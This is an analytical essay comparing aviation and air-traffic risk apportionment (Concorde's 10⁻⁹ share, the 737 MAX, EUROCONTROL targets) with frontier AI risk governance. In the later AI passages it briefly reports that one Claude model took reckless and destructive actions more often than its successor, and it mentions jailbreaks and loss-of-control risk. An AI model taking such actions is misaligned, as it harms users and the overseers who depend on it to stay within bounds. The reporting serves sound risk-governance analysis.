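# Fixed risk shares and fast-changing AI systems

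## What a risk share is and how engineers set one

In safety engineering, risk apportionment means dividing a total risk target among the things that could cause a given harm. The target is the highest probability or rate of that harm that engineers will accept from all sources together, and a risk share is the part of it that one source may use. On an aircraft, for example, the team that designs the brakes can work to its own share without waiting for the team that designs the flight controls. Engineers usually set the shares once, during design, and the shares stay valid as long as the system, its use and its boundary stay much the same. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are less stable. Developers update them often, users find new abilities in them after release, and other companies build them into new products, so it is doubtful that a share set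 in advance could stay valid for them.

### The Concorde figures

The case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers Concorde's place in the history of risk arithmetic. The document is an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that a large airplane's systems are safe enough.

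The British Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. It estimated, roughly, that ten percent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. From these two figures it derived a limit for Concorde:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The total risk target in the example is one catastrophic system failure in ten million hours. (The FAA currently defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.) This target is itself a share, one tenth of the overall accident rate, with the rest left for causes outside the aircraft's systems.

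The Concorde standard set one limit for all catastrophic failure conditions together and none for any single condition. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the airplane, such as a complete loss of pitch control, that one or more failures or errors bring about. During certification, however, the authority found that adding up every hazard to check the total was onerous and somewhat impractical. So the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which carried the Concorde rules over to other airplanes, assumed that an airplane has no more than one hundred system failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and allotted each one an equal share of the total, or one hundredth.

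10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

That division is the apportionment, and each failure condition's risk share is one in a billion per flight hour. An engineer could then compare the probability of a single failure condition with that number.

In the parallel European guidance, the regulator concedes that it assumed the figure of one hundred "arbitrarily" (quoted in Daniels, 2024, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers). The regulator's reason is that nobody can tell whether a design meets the total until someone has analysed all its systems together numerically. The share replaces that check, which was too hard to make, but it can fail. A design with 150 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would pass every individual test and exceed the total by half.

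All these figures are rates, so calculating a number of accidents also requires the exposure, meaning how much the system is used. Aviation measures exposure in flight hours. The FAA defines a failure condition's average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers predict it will occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by those airplanes' total expected flight hours. For example, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 100,000 hours would fly 10⁸ hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur an average of 0.1 times over the life of that fleet. One hundred such conditions, each at its limit, would produce an average of ten catastrophes. A fleet ten times as large would have a hundred, even though every condition stayed within its risk share.

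A safety margin is the gap that engineers deliberately leave between the estimated risk and the permitted limit. The division by one hundred leaves no margin unless the airplane has fewer than a hundred such conditions. The FAA lists safety margins among the design techniques that allow for unforeseeable conditions, and it asks for extra conservatism wherever a manufacturer cannot validate the data or assumptions on which an acceptable result depends. Experience in service can later justify relaxing that conservatism, for example by checking less often. The FAA also allows some leeway because failure data for components are seldom precise. It may accept a calculated result within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

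### How much weight the numbers bear

The FAA uses these figures to evaluate hazards that are "statistically controllable", not as accident-rate goals or expectations. Meeting them is some evidence that a design complies, but it may not be enough. If experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable.

The numbers rest on an older rule, fail-safe design. The designer must assume that any single part will fail during any flight, however improbable that is, and must ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. Designers therefore cannot use the 10⁻⁹ share to justify a single point of failure, and the British requirements excluded single failures from it from the start. In practice, the share applies to combinations of failures, such as the loss of a main system when its backup has already failed.

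Engineers do not set a number for every hazard. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify errors by flight crews. Mistakes in requirements, design or software fall under development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous when the consequences could be more severe. Certain emergency-evacuation equipment is exempt from the probability rule because so many circumstances can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios. The agency still requires this equipment to be safe, but through particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The same approach may be relevant in other fields where a hazard's probability depends on an open-ended set of situations.

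The values have not changed since Concorde, and the FAA says that the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable. This record is good evidence for the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgment and arithmetic, but it cannot show that 10⁻⁹ was the right share or that the arithmetic alone would have been enough.

### What the method takes as given

A share of 10⁻⁹ applies to an airplane under stated conditions. The FAA asks for convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure will not occur when the manufacturer builds the airplane to the approved design and the operator flies and maintains it by approved procedures. The analysis therefore assumes a fixed design and treats every airplane of a type as the same.

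Engineers also know the list of functions. Early in the project they carry out a functional hazard assessment, which identifies what the airplane and its systems do and what would happen if a function failed or misbehaved. They update it as the design develops. They also write down each system's functions, boundaries and interfaces. This sets the system boundary, which determines the parts and uses that the assessment covers. Without this list, it would be hard to say which functions the hundred failure conditions relate to.

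An airplane's use is predictable. The calculation uses the average length and profile of a flight, and the flight manual describes the envelope within which the airplane normally operates. Finally, an authority approves changes. A company that modifies a certificated airplane must at least assess how the modification affects the existing safety assessment.

If one of these conditions no longer holds, the 10⁻⁹ stays in the documents, but nobody knows whether the airplane meets it. The remedy is reapportionment, which means dividing the total again after the estimates, hazard sources or boundaries have changed. For this to happen reliably, someone needs a reassessment trigger, a date, measurement or event that obliges them to estimate the risk again. In aviation, a proposed modification is one such event.

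### The same terms applied to a coding assistant

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on a language model. A model version is one particular set of trained weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. If the company swaps in new weights, it has a new model version, even if the assistant's name stays the same. The scaffold is the software around the weights that lets the model read a customer's files, run tests, try again after a failure or pass parts of a job to other copies of itself. The product is what the customer buys, which includes the model version, scaffold, permissions, safeguards and interface.

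Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, more computing or fine-tuning (a short course of further training). Suppose the assistant completes single lines of code at launch. Six months later, with the same weights and a better scaffold, it repairs whole programs overnight. This is a post-deployment gain, an increase in what a released model can do without anyone training a new model from scratch. An assessor who looked only at the weights would see no change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that improved scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model's own capabilities stay constant.

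The system boundary is harder to draw for an AI system than for an airplane. It could include only the weights, the weights and the company's own scaffold, or the whole product running on a customer's servers with the customer's passwords. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found limited guidance on drawing boundaries for modular systems that combine parts from several vendors, and no standard way to list dependencies.

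Exposure has an equivalent too, perhaps the number of tasks that the assistant runs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build something similar into a model of deliberate misuse. For each route of attack they write expected harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from one success. They then multiply by a factor for the way the developer releases the model. Public access through a programming interface counts as 1, restricted access as less, and openly downloadable weights can count as more. Both N and the release factor can rise while the model version stays exactly as it was. The values that they insert are illustrative assumptions of their own, so the formula is useful here for where it places exposure and not for any estimate of the risk.

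### Whether anyone assigns shares of AI risk

No regulator or developer currently appears to assign numerical shares of catastrophic AI risk, and most have not set a total to divide. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A year later, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found that none expressed risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept.

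State legislation has a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues describe them, define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, with thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured and more than one billion dollars in damage. These thresholds don't limit how probable such harm may be.

Developers mostly have capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues define as predefined capabilities at which additional safety measures become necessary. Some policies arrange them in risk tiers, which are bands of capability or risk with set safeguards for each. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this practice with aviation's 10⁻⁹ and note that a capability threshold is a proxy that does not directly express the likelihood and severity of harm. Such thresholds cannot be added together or treated as fractions of a total.

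Policies have changed since the review of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026 and now has a section on risk reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is a step toward what aviation does, but a risk share also needs a limit to compare the estimate with and a rule for dividing that limit.

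The nearest thing to such a rule is a proposal in *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) to give an AI system a total risk budget, split it among datasets, hardware and models, and continually estimate how much of it the system is using. The proposal doesn't set amounts, so someone would still have to specify the harm and the acceptable budgets for each field of use. *CENTRY* calls the three-way split a deliberately restricted first approximation and lets users of the framework add deployment context, human oversight and external tools as components. Much of what changed in the coding assistant between launch and the sixth month falls under these optional components.

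There are still decent reasons to want the aviation method. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits in a common unit would let a company hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard and allocate its safety effort consistently. Fixing a limit beforehand also makes it harder to justify whatever risk estimate comes later. Their main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they would use risk limits chiefly to help set capability thresholds.

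The kind of hazard is another difficulty. The external events in the FAA's definition do not include sabotage or similar intentional acts, but two of the three risk categories that Anterola and colleagues find the main developers tracking, cyber and biological risk, involve people who intend harm. Unlike a worn valve, an attacker who fails can change tactics and try again.

Fixed numerical shares have thus been proposed for frontier AI but not adopted. The FAA can defend its numbers by pointing to decades of acceptable service. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so the case for using the method there depends on whether the conditions that held for an airliner also hold for a model and the products people build on it.

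## What the arithmetic of a fixed share assumes

When a harm can come from n sources, the total risk for a year is

R = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + pₙEₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that one use of source i causes the harm, Eᵢ is the source's exposure, measured as the number of uses in the year, and R is the expected number of harmful events. The risk shares s₁ to sₙ add up to the total risk target T, and source i complies if pᵢEᵢ ≤ sᵢ. An assessor checks this on a particular day, and the result holds only while pᵢEᵢ stays at or below sᵢ. Even if every listed source complies, R is sure to stay within T only while the list of sources is complete.

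*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies by the size of the harm, as Anterola and colleagues do. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and splits exposure into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. So for misuse, the relevant exposure is attempted attacks, not all the tasks customers run.

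Suppose the coding assistant causes a harmful event once in a hundred million tasks, and customers run a hundred million tasks a year. The expected number of events is one a year, which is within a share of two. If customers run three times as many tasks, the assistant exceeds its share, although each task is as safe as before. A new scaffold that triples the probability of harm per task has the same effect. If the number of tasks and the probability per task both rise by half, the expected number is 2.25 events a year, which exceeds the share, although either increase alone would have been acceptable.

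Small tests can easily miss the effect of exposure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average it produces one such output a day, though the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, since some days have several. A tester who tried a thousand queries would see no harmful output 99.9 percent of the time.

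Exposure (E) and probability (p) can also rise together. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's chance of producing a given unwanted behavior and found that the highest chance in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. Wider use therefore turns up queries that are more likely to produce the behavior. If users share those queries, the increase in E also raises p.

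The sum can also gain a term. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can read very long inputs. An assessor may have considered only the biological knowledge a model acquired in training, but a model that reads long inputs can also help with knowledge from documents a user supplies. Nobody has set a share for that route, so the total can exceed T even if every existing source stays within its share. Combinations of capabilities may also add terms, because two capabilities that are each below the level of concern may be dangerous together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessors cannot specify and bound the failures of a general-purpose model as engineers can for an airplane.

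### How long a margin lasts

Let r be the estimated risk on the day of assessment and let the permitted risk be m times r. If risk doubles every d months, it is r × 2^(t/d) after t months. It reaches the limit when 2^(t/d) = m, which gives

t = d × log₂(m)

A tenfold margin is used up after log₂(10), or about 3.32, doublings of risk. That takes about 20 months if risk doubles every six months and about 10 months if it doubles every three. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured a doubling time for catastrophic AI risk.

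| Safety margin | Risk doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1,000 times | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |

Each further factor of ten adds the same number of months, however large the margin already is, so a long service life requires a very large initial margin. Thirty years is 360 months, or 60 doublings at d = 6, so the initial margin would have to be 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. If the limit were one event a year, the designer would have to show on the first day that the event happens less than once in 2⁶⁰ years, about 80 million times the age of the universe.

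No engineer could show this, and the growth could not continue for that long, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ reaches certainty after about thirty doublings. The calculation is therefore a test of the method, not a forecast. A tenfold margin would last thirty years if risk doubled only about every nine years, which is closer to the stability that a fixed share needs. The result depends heavily on compounding. If risk instead grew by the same amount, r, every six months, a tenfold margin would last 54 months and a thirty-year life would need a 61-fold margin.

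A six-month doubling time doesn't require extreme growth in either factor. If p doubles every a months and E every b months, their product doubles every d months, where 1/d = 1/a + 1/b. If each doubles once a year, the product doubles every six months.

The margin must also cover mistakes in the first estimate. If the true risk on the first day is k times the estimate, the time available falls to d × log₂(m/k). An error of a factor of three, which the FAA allows, would cut the 20 months to about 10. Errors in AI risk estimates may be much larger. Murray and colleagues compared nine cybersecurity experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies with those of language models prompted to act as experts. The human estimates of the increase in risk due to AI were higher, in places by more than a factor of ten. An error of that size would use up a tenfold margin before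 the risk grew at all. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Verbal estimates are open to the same doubt. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an external organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Any margin calculated from "very low" therefore has little support, although the review doesn't establish that the risk was higher. An estimate can also rise because of new information alone. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its intended values) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of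 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Equal shares and a moved boundary

Suppose a regulator divides T equally among five models with five different owners, so that each owner holds 20 percent. One owner splits its model into a coding model and a chat model, which divide the old model's users between them. Total exposure and the probability of harm per use stay the same, so the actual risk does too. If the regulator divides T equally among the models again, each of the six gets a sixth, and the owner with two models holds a third of T. The other four owners' combined share falls from 80 percent to two thirds, although they changed nothing. An owner who split one model into six would hold 60 percent.

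If the shares stay at 20 percent, a sixth model raises the permitted total to 120 percent of T. Aviation's fixed limit of 10⁻⁹ per failure condition has the same weakness, because a manufacturer could double its allowance by listing one condition as two, although regulators there can at least review the list.

A better rule keeps the total risk limit fixed when the boundaries between risk sources change. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launch rules once set separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, the FAA replaced them with one limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three. The old limits added up to 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the total hardly changed, although a launch operator could now use nearly all of it on debris. The change was easy because the regulator knew all three sources and already had a limit for each.

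Campos and colleagues would divide a developer's risk budget by capability. A developer that wanted to improve coding, for example, might allot more of the budget to cyber misuse. The developer would gain nothing under this rule by splitting a model, because the number of capabilities would stay the same. It would still need a way to allot part of the budget to a capability that was not on the original list.

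A moving baseline can have a similar effect. Many developers measure marginal risk, which is the increase over a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. If each release may add ten percent to the risk left by the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 without any of them exceeding that limit. Koessler and colleagues raise a related problem with including rivals' expected releases in the baseline. Each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it assumes that the others will.

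### Whether more capability means more risk

The doubling times above are for risk, but developers mostly measure capability. Inferring risk from capability is the weakest part of the argument against fixed shares. Koessler and colleagues point out that harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

A formula quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) separates the steps:

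P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Once a model is certain to have the capability, the first factor is 1 and cannot grow. A better model then adds risk only if it makes misuse more common or more likely to succeed.

Risk can nevertheless jump when AI makes the hardest step of an attack easier. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The whole attack succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. Perfecting both easy steps raises that only to 1 percent, but raising the hard step to 0.5 brings it to about 40 percent. Capability could therefore improve for years with little effect on risk until it helps with the hard step. The language-model estimates used by Murray and colleagues often came with this kind of reasoning. For attacks on large infrastructure, the reason given was that the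 AI of late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every task in the benchmarks probably could.

Experts in biology expect something similar. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 of them to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so at d = 6 it would use up almost 14 months of margin at once. These estimates are judgments about an event with hardly any data behind it, and they may be far wrong.

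Another study suggests a weaker link. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports on a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with language models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent, respectively. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is poor evidence about what current models can do.

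The forecasters' conditional estimates are more useful here. If a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with language models and 5 percent without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Five times the skill would thus mean a little over twice the risk. If that relation held throughout and the gain in skill doubled every six months, risk would double about every 11 months, and a tenfold margin would last about 38 months instead of 20. Putting a capability doubling time straight into the formula may therefore give an answer that is far too short.

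Safeguards can keep the usable hazard flat while capability rises. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model far outperformed the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it performs much like the older model on cyber tasks. This holds only while the classifiers work and attackers can't reach a version without them.

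Better safeguards could reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the expert survey, also asked about a world in which AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza virus. The median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies took measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI developers control only the first of these measures. The probability of harm per use may also fall between versions. Anthropic found substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. The evidence from the cyber models is weaker. Estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios when attackers used the AI of the time, but Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow ranges that the language-model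 estimators gave.

A lower probability per use doesn't guarantee a lower total. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable, and people gave it more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's comparison with a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because the seasoned guide leads harder climbs. Similarly, p for a given task may have fallen while the tasks became more dangerous and more numerous.

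Capability growth alone does not show that risk is growing, let alone at the same rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models danger as depending on both capability and safety knowledge. In this model, hazards add up over time, but knowledge gained now also protects later, stronger systems. The case against fixed shares requires only that risk changes in ways that are hard to predict. Even if risk falls, a fixed share is wrong, because it reserves part of T that another source could have used.

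### Shares set on a forecast path

A defender of advance apportionment could reply that shares need not be constant, since the regulator could publish a schedule that sets a different share for each source at each date. Campos and colleagues propose some of the planning this would require. Before training a model, developers would use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it, to predict which capability thresholds the model will cross, and would prepare the safeguards in time. A risk model gives the minimum strength of safeguards for a given risk tolerance and level of capability. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a certain level of security to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below one percent.

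The shares on such a path must still add up to T at every date. If the risk from every source doubles every six months and T stays fixed, a schedule can raise one source's share only by lowering another's, for instance by shifting some of it from a model near retirement to its successor. For a source whose share does not grow, safeguards would have to offset every doubling, which means a 32-fold reduction within 30 months. A forecast path is therefore largely a timetable for safeguards, and it works only if they are ready on time and strong enough.

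Setting the path would require predicting, for every date, what each model can do with the best available scaffold, how often people will use or attack it, and how well its safeguards and society's other defenses will work. It would also require predicting how much damage one success causes, which new sources of risk will appear, and where the boundaries between them will lie. Scaling laws help with part of the capability forecast. The method of Jones and colleagues helps with exposure, since it forecast rare behaviors across up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests contained, but it needs a model that already exists. Murray and colleagues' mapping could turn a predicted benchmark score into a predicted risk without a new survey of experts. It would still depend on the original experts' assumptions about attackers and defenders, and once models solve every task in a benchmark,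 the score can't measure further gains.

Errors in timing can cause large errors in predicted risk. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, although most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute survey had not expected this until after 2030. If risk doubled every six months, a path that was five years late would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Campos and colleagues accept that developers must keep measuring capabilities during training to check the predictions. But if developers correct the path whenever a measurement differs from it, they are no longer using shares set in advance.

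## How aviation, air traffic control and nuclear power handle change after shares are set

Engineers sometimes keep risk shares fixed after setting them, but all three fields provide for later review. Aviation has kept its 10⁻⁹ limit, but manufacturers must revisit the assessment behind it whenever they modify an airplane. European air traffic authorities derived their limit from a traffic forecast and planned to review it. The US nuclear regulator examines how much risk a change would add to a plant and, unless the increase is very small, the plant's total risk as well.

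### Modified airplanes

A modification may change one system or many, so the FAA decides case by case how a company must show that the changed airplane is still safe enough. For a small change, a simple statement that the existing safety assessment still applies may suffice. A major redesign may need a new plan for showing compliance, much like the plan for a new airplane.

The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, determines which edition of the safety rules a design change must meet. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force when the company applies for approval. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the company may use older rules. A change is automatically significant if the airplane no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer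 hold. The FAA also considers each change together with earlier relevant ones, which makes it harder to avoid the newer rules by splitting a large redesign into small steps.

The test on assumptions is close to what a risk share needs, but neither the rule nor the circular requires anyone to reapportion the risk. If a modification creates a new catastrophic failure condition, that condition gets its own allowance of 10⁻⁹, and nobody reduces the allowances of the others. The total allowed risk can therefore rise gradually, although an airplane type rarely gains many such conditions at once.

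Companies other than the manufacturer also modify airplanes. If the manufacturer won't release its proprietary data, the company making the change may have to write its own safety assessment of the changed parts and the parts they affect. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model could face the same problem.

Some checks happen on a schedule, whether or not anything has been modified. A backup system can fail without anyone noticing, so manufacturers set inspection intervals that limit how long such a failure can last. Suppose a main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and its backup fails unnoticed at 10⁻⁵. If mechanics check the backup every 100 hours, it is out of order 0.05 percent of the time on average, and the airplane loses both systems at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If they check it every 1,000 hours, the same design loses both at about 5 × 10⁻⁹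 per hour, which is five times the limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

These rules did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the MAX as a change to the 737, a design from the 1960s. One new feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail.

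Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers and let it move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A wrong reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly, as happened on both flights.

When the FAA certified the airplane, Boeing's safety assessment still rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The numerical limits did not help, because Boeing was using the wrong one. The FAA allows a major failure condition to occur at up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one. The rating also affected the design, since the fail-safe rule would not have let a catastrophic outcome depend on one sensor.

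The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it or the several alerts that pilots would then face. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers said they did not. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The review recommended revising the changed product rule so that companies would assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

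Poor change control was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators also found that the sensor on the first airplane had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and that the design relied on wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

The first crash did trigger an FAA reassessment of the risk. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, the agency estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Despite this estimate, the FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

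### A limit that falls as traffic grows

European air traffic control had to deal with a change in exposure as traffic grew. States had agreed that the yearly number of accidents should not rise, so they needed the accident rate per flight hour to fall.

EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) describes how a country can calculate one. (EUROCONTROL is the European organization for the safety of air navigation, and ATM stands for air traffic management.) The country first works out how many accidents a year air traffic management has directly contributed to. The regional calculation used accidents from 1988 to 1999 and put that contribution at 2 percent of them. The country then forecasts its flight hours for 2015 and divides:

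permitted rate in 2015 = past accidents per year ÷ flight hours forecast for 2015

In the fourth step, the country compares its national figure with the regional limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one accident in 65 million hours. If the national figure is higher, the country must use the regional limit, but if it is lower, the country may use either. In the fifth step, the country sets its limit, which may be stricter than the regional one.

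Growth of 3.6 percent a year, EUROCONTROL's central scenario in 2003, multiplies traffic by 1.036¹², or about 1.53, in twelve years. To keep the yearly number of accidents constant, the permitted hourly rate has to fall to 1/1.53 of its old value, a reduction of about 35 percent. The other scenarios give different results:

| Yearly traffic growth | Traffic after 12 years | Reduction in permitted hourly rate |
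|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.34 times | 26% |
| 3.6% | 1.53 times | 35% |
| 4.7% | 1.74 times | 42% |

A country without its own forecast should normally use the highest scenario, which gives the strictest limit.

The choice in the fourth step can undo the adjustment. For example, a hypothetical country might have had 2 million flight hours in 2003 and an average of 0.03 relevant accidents a year, or three in a century. If its traffic grew 3.6 percent a year, it would have about 3.06 million flight hours in 2015 and a permitted rate of 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour. If it adopted the looser regional limit instead, it could have 0.047 accidents a year, 58 percent more than in 2003. EUROCONTROL notes that some countries read the agreement as a promise about their own accidents, which would prevent them from choosing the regional limit.

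EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the first national calculations would be very uncertain and recommended regular reviews with the latest data. The traffic forecasts turned out to be a large source of error. In *Safety Risk Assessment Process for multi-ANSP changes*, Brüggen compared EUROCONTROL's target with a newer scheme from a group of air navigation providers in central Europe. The newer scheme was about four times less strict per flight, and Brüggen attributed a factor of two to the excessive traffic forecasts behind EUROCONTROL's target. The newer scheme assumed that traffic would grow by only 16 percent between 2007 and 2018, or about 1.4 percent a year.

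The forecast was too high, which made the limit stricter than necessary and at worst wasted money or reduced capacity. A forecast that was too low would have allowed more accidents than intended. For the same reason, underestimating the growth of AI use would be more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Dividing the air traffic target

The regional limit covers air traffic management as a whole, so someone still has to divide it among radar, communications, controllers and procedures. EUROCONTROL's draft guide *TLS Apportionment Method* (2003) accounts for the collision risk that would remain even if the system never failed. Designers subtract this risk from the target level of safety (TLS), and only the difference is available for failures.

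For example, suppose the target is 15.5 accidents per billion flight hours and a system working perfectly would leave a risk of 5. The allowance for failures is then 10.5. If denser traffic raised the remaining risk to 10, that allowance would drop to 5.5, even though the target and the equipment had not changed. Designers following the draft also record their assumptions about the airspace, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, because the required accuracy of the surveillance equipment depends on that distance. If the distance later changed, they could see which requirements to recalculate.

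EUROCONTROL fixed the regional target until 2015 and expected to tighten it in later years. It designed its method for dividing the target to work with whatever value was in force, so a new target would not require a new method.

The system boundary was less settled. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, another draft, reports that several navigation projects had trouble choosing suitable targets. Different groups drew the boundary of air traffic management differently, the boundary might change significantly in future, and some projects also affected the airplane or its flight deck. The draft proposes starting with accidents from all causes, sorted by type and phase of flight, and separating out air traffic management's contribution only if a project needs it. Moving the boundary then changes how analysts divide the total but not the total.

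There was little data for this. Large Western jets had 129 fatal accidents worldwide from 1990 to 2002. Air traffic management could significantly influence 65 of them, but only three of those were mid-air collisions. The draft derived an illustrative limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for air traffic management, about 60 percent above the official one. The difference between these two reasonable methods was larger than the change that twelve years of traffic growth would have made to the limit.

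Members of the central European group used fundamentally different safety criteria, so a change that affected airspace in several countries could pass in one and fail in another. The joint scheme that Brüggen describes assumes a hundred hazards per air traffic unit, the same number the British chose for catastrophic failure conditions after Concorde. It also lets assessors estimate only the difference that a change makes, or use a proxy for risk. For instance, when a control tower replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones, controllers may spend more time looking down at their desks instead of out of the window. Assessors can require that this head-down time does not increase and then measure it in a simulator. AI capability thresholds are also proxies, but the European scheme requires assessors to justify a proxy for the particular change.

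### Nine years above the target

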